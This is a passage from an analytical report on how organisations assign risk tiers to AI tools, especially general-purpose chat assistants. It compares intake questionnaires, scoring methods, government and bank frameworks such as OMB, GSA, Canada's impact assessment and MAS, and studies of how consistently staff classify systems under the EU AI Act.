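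Some of the blanks are there because agencies were late to fill them in. Agencies published their inventories in January 2026, before the April deadline for the minimum practices, and DHS filled in most of its missing sections only in July. Compliance had been weak before, too. In an earlier review, GAO found that only 10 of 23 agencies had carried out all the AI requirements that applied to them, including preparing an inventory.

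### GSA's three tiers

Agencies can add their own tiers to OMB's category. *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Whitman, 2025) describes three tiers for AI uses at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages government buildings and purchasing. GSA also operates USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' models through a chat window or their own software.

| GSA tier | How people reach the AI | GSA's examples | Uses from the worked example |
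|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Through the USAi chatbot | Drafting, meeting summaries, policy questions | Meeting summaries, applicant ranking |
| 2 | Through programs that call a model | Procurement documents, data correction, agents that chain tasks together | Credit decisions |
| 3 | Through features inside existing tools | Face matching, help-desk tickets, energy forecasts for buildings | None |

According to Whitman, the tiers reflect integration, technical complexity and mission impact, but the examples suggest that they mostly measure integration. Tier 3 includes both the face matching that GSA uses to verify identities on Login.gov, a high-impact use, and the sorting of help-desk tickets, which OMB allows agencies to report collectively. A recruiter's use of the chatbot to rank applicants would be in Tier 1, which GSA describes as "low-risk", and so in a lower tier than ticket sorting.

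Integration is somewhat related to risk, because a model linked to an agency's records can reach more data and an agent can act on its own output. The tiers also help with planning, since a new link to a database needs different engineering and security work from a chat licence. But an intake team that used GSA's tiers as risk tiers would give the least attention to the tools for which staff can most easily invent new uses.

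GSA assesses risk separately. Its AI Safety Team, with members from different parts of the agency, reviews every AI request, including requests to experiment with a tool or buy one. The more senior EDGE board sets the agency's risk tolerance and approves high-impact uses. Before deployment, each of these uses needs an impact statement, a plan for independent evaluation and the results of real-world tests. Adding AI to an existing IT tool triggers a new security authorisation.

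Production systems must also be registered again every year, and the team reassesses a use after a cybersecurity or privacy incident involving AI. These safeguards are better than a single approval at intake, but Whitman does not report results, such as how many uses the team has refused or how often a review has changed a rating.

For a chatbot, the annual renewal helps only if it includes a check on how people have been using it. Suppose the owner of the USAi chatbot renews its registration in March and a recruiter starts using it to rank applicants in April. The ranking could continue for eleven months before the next renewal, and could go unnoticed then too if the owner only confirmed that the chatbot still supports drafting and summaries. GSA's usage data might reveal the ranking sooner, but Whitman mainly describes records of activity, performance and cost, in which comparing CVs could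 look much like summarising reports. To find the recruiter, GSA would probably have to ask the human resources office or examine a sample of prompts, which would raise privacy questions.

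## How do intake questionnaires turn answers into a tier?

OMB leaves officials to judge whether an output is "a principal basis" for a decision. Many organisations try to make such judgements more consistent with an intake questionnaire. Whoever wants the tool answers questions about it, and a scoring rule converts the answers into a tier. Two organisations with different scoring rules can collect identical answers and assign different tiers.

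### Questions on the form

A typical form covers:

- the tool's purpose
- its users, and how well they know its limits
- the people it affects
- the data it receives
- its effect on decisions
- its autonomy, and the other software it can operate
- its exposure to the public
- its vendor and model version

When the recruiter in the earlier example began using the assistant to rank applicants, the vendor, the model version and the assistant's autonomy stayed the same. If a form's score depends mostly on such facts about the tool, the new use will hardly change it.

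The Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is one of the more detailed public forms. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (Government of Canada, 2025) gives the wording of its questions. The table shortens some of them and adds plausible answers for the recruiter's ranking, as if the employer were a federal department.

| Subject | Question, shortened | Answer for the applicant ranking |
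|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which administrative decision does the system make or support? | Which applicants to interview |
| Category | Does the decision concern health, economic interests, employment or another listed area? | Employment |
| Role in the decision | Is the automation full or partial? | Partial, because a recruiter uses the ranking |
| Discretion | Does the system make assessments that require judgement? | Yes |
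| Reversibility | How reversible are the effects? | Difficult to reverse once someone else has the job |
| Data | Does the system use personal information about the people the decision affects? | Yes, from their CVs |
| Connections | Will the system interface with other IT systems? | No |
| Supplier | Who developed and configured it, and has anyone customised it? | A vendor, with no customisation |

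Officials must also describe how they will limit the system to the client needs they identified. This question is nearly a formality for a tool with one job, but it may be the most useful one on the form for a chat assistant. The recruiter could use the assistant to rank applicants only because nobody had limited it to meeting notes.

Other questions suit a purchased assistant less well. Officials must say whether the training data represent the people the department serves, and whether biases in the data could lead to discrimination. A department that licenses a closed model usually can't know, and both questions have an "unsure" option with space for an explanation. Officials must also say whether the model is "discriminative" or "generative". The examples given of generative models are linear discriminant analysis and naive Bayes, two classical statistical methods, so "generative" doesn't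 mean what a chatbot buyer would expect.

The answers are also useful after the firm has set the tier. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, reviewed how banks manage AI in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). According to Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence*, the inventories it describes record the approved scope of use, including the purpose, the application and other relevant conditions. An auditor can compare an entry such as "approved for meeting summaries" with what staff are doing, which isn't possible if the entry is only "approved, low risk".

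### Three ways to reach a tier

A firm can add up the scores, usually after giving some questions more weight, and set the tier by the total. It can instead set the tier by the single most serious answer. It can also use gate questions, where one particular answer forces a tier regardless of the others.

The following scores are invented to show how the methods differ. Each of the eight subjects gets 0 to 3 points and has equal weight. The last two columns describe the same assistant as an intake team might first see it, with its purpose given as "general productivity" or as "unknown". In the "unknown" column, the person filling in the form also can't say whom the tool will affect, what data it will receive or how it will influence decisions.

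| Subject | Meeting summaries | Applicant ranking | "General productivity" | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 0 | 3 | 0 | ? |
| Users | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| People affected | 1 | 3 | 1 | ? |
| Data | 1 | 2 | 1 | ? |
| Effect on decisions | 0 | 2 | 0 | ? |
| Autonomy and tool access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exposure to the public | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vendor and model version | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total out of 24** | **4** | **12** | **4** | **2, if "?" counts as 0** |

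Suppose a total of 8 or less means low risk, 9 to 16 medium and 17 or more high. Under the highest-answer method, 0 or 1 means low, 2 medium and 3 high. The gate sends any tool for hiring or lending to the high tier and holds any form on which the purpose is unknown. The total determines the tier for the rest.

| Method | Meeting summaries | Applicant ranking | "General productivity" | "Unknown" |
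|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Highest answer | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Gate | Low | High | Low | No tier until someone answers |

Applicant ranking gets the maximum score for purpose and for people affected, but its total puts it only in the medium tier. It gets two zeros because the chat window can't act on its own and the public never sees it. However, the assistant's inability to send email doesn't reduce the harm to an applicant whom the ranking wrongly rejects.

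Giving some questions more weight helps only a little. If the firm doubled the points for purpose and effect on decisions, applicant ranking would score 17 out of 30, or 57%, which is still in the middle third of the scale. If the firm changed only the weight of the purpose question, that question would have to count more than five times as much as each of the others to move applicant ranking into the top third, which would nearly make it a gate.

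With the highest-answer method, harmless answers can't dilute a serious one. US agencies have long used the same principle in information security, where they follow the federal standard FIPS 200 and rate a system by the highest of its ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The drawback is that a single question with too high a top score can put a use in too high a tier. If the firm gave 3 points to any vendor that won't disclose its model version, a tool for summarizing meetings could end up in the same tier as one for hiring.

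Gates are quick to apply and easy to explain. The EU's profiling rule is a gate, since no exception applies to a system that profiles people, and OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses resembles one. But a gate catches only the uses its authors thought of, and applicants who know about it can word their answers to avoid it. A firm can reduce both problems by applying the gates first and then adding up the scores for any use they don't catch. The total works well for distinguishing between ordinary cases, such as an assistant that drafts internal notes and one that drafts replies to customers.

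### "General productivity" and "unknown"

An assistant with the purpose "general productivity" gets the same 4 points as one for meeting summaries, and all three methods put it in the low tier. The firm truthfully answers no to the gate question because, at intake, it has no plan to use the assistant for hiring or lending.

The "unknown" form scores even lower, with 2 points, although the firm knows less about this tool than about the meeting summaries. Averaging only the answered questions doesn't solve the problem. The four answers on this form total 2 points and the eight for meeting summaries total 4, so both average 0.5, and the result doesn't show that any answers were missing.

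The firm could count every unknown answer as 3 instead. The total would then be 14, which gives a medium tier, and the highest-answer method would give a high tier. This is more cautious, but it gives people a reason to write "general productivity" rather than admit that they don't know.

A better screening question would be whether staff can use the tool for tasks that the form doesn't list. For a general-purpose assistant the answer is always yes, and a reviewer can check it in a few minutes by reading the vendor's website or trying the tool. The question would catch tools whose intended use is entered as "general productivity" as well as those entered as "unknown". The form also needs an outcome for "yes", such as approval for named uses only, because a reviewer can't tell from that answer how risky the unlisted tasks will be.

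### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's form, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, uses the additive method. As last updated on 28 May 2026, it has 65 questions that add to the risk score and 41 about mitigation. According to the Government of Canada, a federal directive makes the form mandatory for any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make or support an administrative decision about a client.

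| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the maximum (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| **All areas** | **65** | **169** | **100%** |

The points from these areas make up the raw impact score. The department then adds up its mitigation points for consultations, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. If it has at least 80% of the 77 available points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level.

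| Level | Impact | Score | Raw scores that the deduction moves down a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% | None |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | 26% to about 29% |
| III | High | 51–75% | 51% to about 59% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | 76% to about 88% |

For example, a project with 95 of the 169 points has a raw score of 56%, which is Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 48%, which is Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it gets no deduction, because the threshold is 80% of 77, or 61.6.

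The level determines which safeguards the directive requires, such as the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement. Because planned safeguards can lower the level, they can also reduce the number of compulsory ones. OSFI avoids this for Canadian banks by basing the rating on inherent risk. The deduction for planned safeguards is modest, though, and can never lower a project by more than one level. A department has to complete a new assessment with updated information to lower the level, even if it has carried out the measures that the level requires.

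Because the method adds up points from all areas, the effects of a decision influence the level less than the form's name suggests. The Decision and Impact areas contain most of the questions about what could happen to people, and together they are worth 60 points. A project that got all 60 and nothing elsewhere would score 36%, or "moderate impact", while one that got every point in the other four areas and none in these two would score 64%, or "high impact". Real projects are unlikely to be so lopsided, since a system that seriously affects people usually processes their personal data, which also adds points.

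The Decision and Impact areas made up 39% of the maximum score in an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's form, which had 51 risk questions worth 126 points. They now make up 36%, partly because the System area has grown from one question worth no points to nine questions worth 17. Published scores from the older version aren't directly comparable with current ones.

Officials can tick any of eight categories of decision, and this area of the questionnaire is worth 8 points in total, so ticking "employment" for the recruiter's ranking probably adds one point. Most of the score would come from answers about reversibility, duration, rights, economic interests and personal data.

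More troublingly, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells officials who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but for risk questions it can make a project look safer than it is. A project with 90 points is at Level III, but if two unknown answers lower its score by 6 points, it drops to Level II.

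The instruction makes some sense for the projects the form was designed for. Departments complete the form once at the start of the design phase, when many details are undecided, and again before the system goes into production. By then a team that built a benefits calculator should know what data it uses, so the second assessment can correct the first. The same can't be assumed for a general-purpose assistant, whose uses may be just as unknown when it goes live.

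The form has no option for a tool with no fixed purpose. A department that buys an assistant for meeting notes probably doesn't have to complete the form, because the notes don't support a decision about a client. The assistant then has no impact level, rather than a low one. Once an official uses it to help decide a claim, the directive applies, and the form is much easier to complete because the department can describe a specific decision.

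### Microsoft's sensitive uses

Microsoft uses gates for the AI it develops. In its *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), the team behind a system describes each intended use and the people it affects. The team then considers whether use or misuse of the system could:

- have a consequential impact on someone's legal position or life opportunities
- cause physical or psychological injury
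- threaten human rights

A single match makes the case a "sensitive use", whatever the other answers are, and the team must report it to the company's Office of Responsible AI for further review. Ranking applicants and deciding on credit would both match because they affect life opportunities.

This approach works for a tool with no fixed purpose because its wording includes "misuse." A team that considered only the intended use of a meeting assistant could answer no to all three questions, but it would have to answer yes to the first if it also considered what a recruiter might do with the assistant.

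But the same reasoning applies to nearly every general-purpose assistant, so the triggers flag products for closer review without ranking them. This is manageable for a developer with a specialist office, because its reviewers can examine each product and restrict what it does. It would be harder for a hospital or retailer with two people to review the dozens of tools it buys with built-in assistants. Such a buyer would probably have to apply the triggers to its own planned uses and find another way to deal with the rest.

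### Impact, complexity and reliance in Singapore

The guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued in October 2026 leave financial institutions to work out the details of their own assessments. In the November 2025 draft, MAS proposed that each institution set up a method for rating the "risk materiality" of an AI use case, system or model. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, the method should cover at least impact, complexity and reliance, and rate the risk before and after controls.

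Mondaq explains impact, complexity and reliance as MAS used the terms in its earlier paper. Impact is the effect on customers, the bank and other stakeholders. Complexity concerns the model or system. Reliance reflects how much autonomy the bank gives the AI and how much people are involved.

A bank might rate the three uses of the assistant like this:

| | Meeting summaries | Applicant ranking | Credit decisions |
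|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Low | High | High |
| Complexity | High | High | High |
| Reliance | Low | Medium | High |

Complexity has the same rating in every column because the same model handles all three uses, so the rating can't help the bank tell them apart. Under the highest-answer method, it would put meeting summaries in the top tier. If the bank added the ratings instead, complexity would raise all three scores equally, and a simple scorecard that decides on loans would look safer than the assistant doing the same job.

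In its response to the draft, ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms in Asia, told MAS that risk depends on how a firm uses AI, not on the model. It also said that complexity is an unreliable measure that could burden harmless tools. Its members have an interest in lighter requirements, but the table supports them on this point. Complexity shouldn't set the tier by itself, though it is still worth recording because it affects how hard a fault is to find and what kind of testing the bank needs.

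ASIFMA also asked MAS not to use "use case", "system" and "model" interchangeably. If an institution may assess any of the three, it can give the assistant one rating or three, as with the inventory rows described earlier. The industry has since leaned towards use cases. A consortium of 24 financial firms and other members published a handbook with MAS in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The handbook assesses materiality by use case, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. One bank in the accompanying case studies rates its use cases this way but tracks all its models in a central repository, according to Singapore Law Watch's *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions with case studies*.

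The draft came closer than Canada's form to covering a tool with no fixed purpose. MAS distinguished AI that is integrated into a business process from AI that isn't. Judging by ASIFMA's response, an institution seemed to need only basic AI policies if its staff used AI just for tasks such as summarising research papers. A footnote added that a high-risk use case should count as integrated. The firm's assistant could therefore start under a basic policy, but using it to rank applicants might require the full assessment, even though nobody had connected it to the recruitment software.

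ASIFMA found the boundary unclear because another footnote suggested that controls over the AI's whole life cycle might also apply to non-integrated tools. It proposed treating a tool as integrated if it "can generate client-facing content". But almost any general-purpose assistant can write a letter to a client, so this test would cover the low-risk office tools that ASIFMA wanted to exclude. A test based on whether staff send the content to clients would fit its argument better.

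ASIFMA also raised the concern that if several agents run on one system, an institution may have to list each separately, which could make the inventory unmanageable. It proposed recording the full set of fields for higher-risk uses and a minimal set for the others. That seems reasonable as long as the minimal set includes the purpose and the model, because without them a firm can't tell when a use needs a higher tier.

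Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that financial institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 of the guidelines from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert gives the earlier date for oversight and risk management systems and the later one for life-cycle controls and capability. Banks will therefore probably have to rate their AI a year before the full set of controls that depend on the ratings is due. In 2027, MAS plans to consult the industry on what further guidance the industry needs for agents.

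### US bank guidance after SR 11-7

US banks had a shared framework for model risk from 2011, often called SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve reference number. On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with a new text, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists what they rescinded, including a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

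An intake form that still cites SR 11-7 is out of date, and updating the citation isn't enough. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. That definition covers a credit score but not a meeting summary. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, so the firm's assistant would fall outside it even when it decides on credit.

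The guidance covers a conventional scorecard that estimates whether borrowers will repay, but not a general-purpose assistant that makes the same decisions, even though the assistant is harder to test and its answers may vary with the wording of a prompt. A bank that uses the guidance to decide what needs review could therefore review the scorecard and skip the assistant. The exclusion of generative AI is not a finding that it poses little risk.

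Falling within the guidance's scope matters less in practice than it appears, because the OCC states that the guidance isn't enforceable and that banks won't face supervisory criticism for not following it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and most useful for models that support significant business lines. They also accept that a practice suited to one bank may not suit another that uses its model for a different purpose. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) calls the new approach "materiality-based", but each bank still has to decide which questions to ask and how to combine the answers.

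The agencies said in April that they would soon request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA still described the request as planned. Until guidance follows, a bank's intake form needs its own way to handle these tools. Many forms for financial firms begin with a question about whether the tool is a "model", and a "no" can end the review. For a general-purpose assistant, the form should continue to the questions about purpose, data and decisions even if the answer is "no".

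## How well do staff classify systems with a broad purpose?

An intake form gives consistent tiers only if different people answer its questions the same way. Two careful reviewers of a general-purpose assistant can picture different uses and so answer differently. A few studies have tested how people classify AI, mostly under the EU AI Act.

### A self-service questionnaire at a large company

In *Self-Service or Not?* (2025), Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, from the Technical University of Munich and Siemens, turned the Act's categories into a web questionnaire. Two legal experts checked its logic, and employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff then used the questionnaire to classify AI systems.

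The table gives the order of the questions. The answers are invented and show how two reviewers might assess the chat assistant from the earlier example.

| Question | Reviewer who thinks of meeting summaries | Reviewer who thinks of what staff might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the system within the Act's scope? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Does it meet the definition of an AI system? | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Does it have a prohibited purpose? | No | No |
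| 4. Does product law require an outside assessment of it, or of a product it helps keep safe? | No | No |
| 5. Will it be part of a use listed in Annex III? | No | Yes, recruitment |
| 6. Does an Article 6(3) exception apply, and does the system profile people? | Not needed | No exception, because it profiles applicants |
| 7. Does it interact with people, generate content, recognise emotions or categorise people biometrically? | Yes | Yes |
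| **Result** | **Limited-risk** | **High-risk and limited-risk** |

"Limited-risk" here means that the Act's transparency rules apply, such as the rule that people must know they are dealing with AI. A system can be in both classes at once.

The fifth question, whether the system "will" be part of a listed use, accounts for the whole difference. Its wording encourages a prediction, but the legal test concerns the provider's intended purpose.

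In the first phase, 11 practitioners each classified a system from their own work while sharing their screens with at least two researchers. The systems included a chatbot for cybersecurity information and software that looks for fights in video from trains. In the second phase, 67 people used the questionnaire on their own. The software logged how long they spent on each question and which help they opened. They then rated the experience.

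Schnitzer and colleagues found that the 11 practitioners they observed answered more confidently when a system had a clear purpose, function and context. Those assessing systems with many functions or unsettled features often struggled to classify them confidently. This is the most direct evidence on general-purpose tools, but it is limited because the researchers don't say how many of the 11 had this trouble and didn't compare broad and narrow systems in the larger group.

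The proposed remedy was to ask first about inputs, outputs, purpose, users and human oversight. This should help a team that knows what its system is for but hasn't written it down. It would help less for someone buying a chat assistant, who can describe its first use accurately without knowing what the next one will be.

Several of the observed practitioners also judged hypothetical misuse instead of the intended use when answering the question about prohibited practices, and often misclassified their systems as a result. Schnitzer and colleagues blame the wording of the Act's prohibitions, which emphasises actions and outcomes. Telling staff to ignore misuse would be too simple a correction for general-purpose systems, because under the Commission's later draft guidelines, foreseeable high-risk uses can count as part of a broadly marketed system's purpose. Someone who considers that a recruiter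 might use the system to rank applicants may therefore be closer to the legal test than someone who considers only its use for meeting notes.

### Confidence and calls for help

Ten of the 11 observed practitioners answered a follow-up survey, and half of those who rated their confidence in using the questionnaire on their own said they felt confident. That share may be too high, because the researchers had sometimes clarified questions when asked.

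In the larger group, 21 of the 67 participants reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about product law, which involves knowing when any of 20 EU laws requires an outside assessment. That problem rarely comes up with an AI office assistant, so the figure of 21 doesn't measure how hard general-purpose tools are to classify.

Participants mostly opened definitions and examples. Only six (8.96%) opened an expert's contact details, although expert contact got the highest typical rating in the survey. Schnitzer and colleagues explain that an expert is very helpful to the people who need one and irrelevant to the rest, which fits the polarised ratings.

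That explanation doesn't fully account for the numbers. Only six people opened the contact details, so at least 15 of the 21 who had difficulty didn't look for the expert. Some probably found their answer in the definitions or examples. Others may have guessed, since the researchers warn that uncertain users may proceed with a wrong answer. A firm that relies on staff to ask for help could instead refer them to the expert automatically, for example whenever they answer "unsure" or describe a tool with no fixed purpose.

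The study measured confidence and behaviour more than correctness. The researchers saw some misclassifications but had no answer key for all 78 participants, so they can't say what share chose the right category. All participants worked for one company. The questionnaire also left out the Act's separate scheme for general-purpose *models*, though this matters less for an intake team, which mostly assesses *systems* such as chat assistants.

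### Accuracy and agreement with a decision tree

Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) used an answer key in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*. They recruited 16 people who worked in AI-related fields. *Tough Decisions?*, a 2023 paper by Hanif, Constantino and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that seven had a legal background and nine a technical one.

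Each participant classified four short cases unaided and then four others with a 20-question decision tree. Half of the eight cases were "obvious" because the 2021 draft of the Act mentioned them. Other researchers had called the rest complicated.

| | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on obvious cases | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| Agreement on obvious cases (alpha) | 0.32 | 0.44 |
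| Agreement on complicated cases (alpha) | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Eight people classified each case under each condition, giving 32 answers per condition on the obvious cases. The tree raised the number of correct answers only from 21 to 23. Everyone worked unaided first, so practice alone could explain the difference.

The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

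An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. On the complicated cases, participants who used the tree disagreed 91% as much as they would have by chance. These values are imprecise because there were so few participants and cases, but all are well below 0.67.

The tree seems to have helped where the draft law already gave an answer, but may have made classification worse where people had to interpret the law. One of the tree's early questions asked whether a system could significantly harm fundamental rights, and participants with legal backgrounds and those with technical backgrounds both found such terms hard to apply. Several participants with expertise in ethics tended to classify every system as prohibited.

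The complicated case most like a general-purpose tool was a system for transcribing or enhancing speech. The answer key listed two possible classes for it, high-risk and minimal-risk. Participants who used the tree didn't consider it high-risk and disagreed only about whether transparency rules applied. Two reviewers can therefore agree that a tool belongs in a low tier and both miss a serious use.

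The participants asked for fuller case descriptions, including each system's purpose, data and social context, because without these they had to make assumptions. An intake team that reads only "AI assistant for office productivity" also has to make assumptions about these details.

Hanif and colleagues tested a draft of the Act that had no category for general-purpose AI, and they note that the adopted Act would need a different decision tree.

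### Letting reviewers answer "unclear"

Hanif's participants had to choose a class. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes business use of AI, let its reviewers leave cases open. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), it classified 106 systems for ordinary company functions under the drafts of the Act:

| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
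| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |

The share of unclear cases varied with the kind of work. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, while seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. appliedAI attributed most of the uncertainty to undefined terms in the law, such as "safety component" and the "tasks" that an employer's system might allocate. This problem can arise as easily with a narrow tool as with a broad one.

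The 40% figure is now mainly of historical interest, because the legislators have since changed the text and the Commission has drafted guidelines with many worked examples. appliedAI also asked whether different people would agree on a classification, but didn't measure it. In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) classified German AI products with experts in computer science and law, and had similar trouble because they often couldn't tell whether a provision applied.

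A later study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, used the adopted Act to classify 628 German AI startups. The appliedAI Institute for Europe, a non-profit subsidiary of appliedAI, could not conclusively classify 69 of them (11%), even after manual review. One sold motion-tracking software to sports organisations and clinics, and its public description didn't make clear whether the software could identify individuals.

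The two studies covered different products, so the fall from 40% to 11% doesn't show that classification became easier. The appliedAI Institute for Europe also concludes that the Act's assumption of one "intended purpose" for each use case may not always hold. Its example is document analysis, which could be high-risk in human resources and low-risk in marketing.

### Comparing language models with people

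The appliedAI Institute for Europe used five language models to classify the startups' products by majority vote, and then had two people check the labels. The models' label matched the final human label for 501 (89.6%) of the 559 startups that the institute could classify. The models identified all 142 high-risk startups but also classified 49 low-risk ones as high-risk.

This result probably overstates how well the models would match independent experts. The reviewers saw the models' labels before deciding, which may have drawn them towards the same answer, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The institute doesn't report how often the two reviewers agreed with each other. It also counted only each startup's highest-risk product, so the result wouldn't show if the models missed one high-risk product but correctly flagged another from the same company.

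*Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) reports almost the same rate of agreement, 90%, between a language model and human assessors on 138 uses of AI, but the errors went the other way. In all 14 disagreements, the assessors found too little information to assign a tier, and the model classified the use as "low risk". A firm that used such a model to screen intake forms could put the tools it understands least in its lowest tier.

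High scores on invented cases are weaker evidence of how well general-purpose tools are classified. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 339 scenarios to fit four risk levels. Their classifier, which looks up relevant legal text before it answers, scored 0.85 on F1 for high-risk scenarios. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. But each scenario stated an intended use, and its label came from the instructions used to write it rather than from independent experts.

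The most recent comparison is *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, by Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026). Their software uses a language model to extract facts from a system's documentation, and a fixed script then derives the risk level. Five AI ethics experts, none of them acting as lawyers, gave their own reading of two systems that the software had rated high-risk:

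| System | High-risk | Prohibited | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that ranks CVs for hiring | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool that analyses medical scans and predicts body statistics | 3 | 1 | 1 |

These experts all gave the same answer for the hiring tool, but only three of the ten possible pairs agreed on the scan tool. The researchers had chosen the scan tool because the fact that decided its category was open to dispute. Two experts commented that the documentation alone didn't support the rule the software had applied. The experts had seen the software's output before answering, which could have made them agree more than they would have independently.

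The documentation didn't answer most of the script's questions, leaving 38 of 44 possible facts unknown for the hiring tool and 39 for the scan tool. The hiring tool was still easy to classify because the documents included its purpose, which was the most important fact. A better language model might interpret the law more accurately, but it couldn't identify a future use that isn't in the documents.

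### Would two reviewers give one assistant the same tier?

According to DLA Piper, organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk. Yet none of these studies compared the tiers that several independent reviewers gave the same general-purpose assistant, so there is no reliable estimate of how often two reviewers would agree.

Two reviewers would probably agree on a tier if the form named a clearly listed use, such as ranking job applicants. The five experts all agreed on the hiring tool, which supports this, though it is only one system. If the form said "general productivity", two reviewers who judged only those words might both choose a low tier. If one of them also looked at what the assistant could do, they might well disagree, and the higher tier wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

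Agreement may also be higher in a study than in a firm where a project depends on the classification. Unlike firms, Hanif's participants had no reason to prefer a lower class.

A firm can test its own form by giving the same description of an assistant to five or six reviewers, who work separately and write down a tier and the uses they had in mind. If they imagined the same uses but chose different tiers, the firm should clarify its questions or scoring rule. If they imagined different uses, clearer wording wouldn't be enough, and the firm would have to decide which uses it was approving.

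## What tier does a model get while its uses are unknown?

When a general-purpose assistant reaches intake, the firm may know only one of its uses, but the inventory entry still needs a tier. The firm could adopt one of five policies:

1. approve the tool once at a baseline tier, then register and tier each later use
2. give the tool a provisional high tier until the firm knows its uses
3. approve a closed list of uses and forbid the rest
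4. set the tier by the worst use that reviewers can reasonably foresee
5. set the tier by the tool's capabilities and access, such as its data, its connections and its autonomy

### What official guidance leaves open

NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) is a voluntary companion to the agency's January 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. The profile lets organisations keep their existing risk tiers or revise them, and lists factors to consider when revising. Organisations can assess some of these factors from the tool itself, such as its links to other IT systems, any new security vulnerabilities and the potential for malicious use. Others, including harm to fundamental rights and unequal effects on different groups, depend mostly on how the tool is used.

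NIST doesn't specify how many tiers to have, how to weigh the factors or which tier suits a tool with no known use. Its advice to measure risk in the context of use fits the first policy, but its suggestion to use different controls for foundation models, fine-tuned models and embedded tools is closer to the fifth.

Bank supervisors also leave much of the choice to firms. The US guidance on model risk does not cover generative AI, and American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that bankers will have to resolve many concerns about AI themselves, especially about agents. According to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), Singapore's new guidelines leave the details to financial institutions, which remain accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide.

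### A baseline for the tool and a tier for each use

Under the first policy, the firm approves the assistant once, with rules that apply to everyone who uses it. Anyone who wants to use it for something new fills in a short form, and the new use gets its own tier.

Most of the Singapore banks reviewed in MAS's *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* also had baseline standards for all AI and added stricter ones where the risk was higher or the use had special requirements. Banks required independent validation of higher-risk AI before deployment, while most used peer review for the rest. US agencies take a similar approach when they put a chatbot under an acceptable-use policy and apply OMB's minimum practices only to high-impact uses.

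MAS also warns banks not to assume that AI approved in one jurisdiction is approved in another, because the data and assumptions may differ. The same reasoning applies when an office that uses an assistant for meeting notes starts using it for hiring.

The policy fails if staff don't register their uses. A recruiter who types a new prompt into an approved tool may not realise this counts as a new use. Registration also takes time. ASIFMA (2026) told MAS that keeping full records for every use, model, system and third-party feature could be an "immense operational burden" and discourage firms from adopting AI. It proposed shorter records for lower-risk uses, which should also make staff more willing to register them.

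ASIFMA also asked whether MAS expected firms to find their AI with automated discovery tools, manual attestations (signed statements from staff) or both. Neither method is likely to reveal the recruiter's ranking. A discovery tool can detect an unknown program calling a model, but the recruiter's session would look like normal use of an approved product. An attestation from the recruiter's manager would also miss the ranking if the manager doesn't know about it.

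### The cost of reviewing uses

Suppose a firm has 200 uses of AI, 10 of them high-risk, and that a full review takes 40 hours and a light one takes 2.

| Situation | Calculation | Hours | High-risk uses with baseline controls only |
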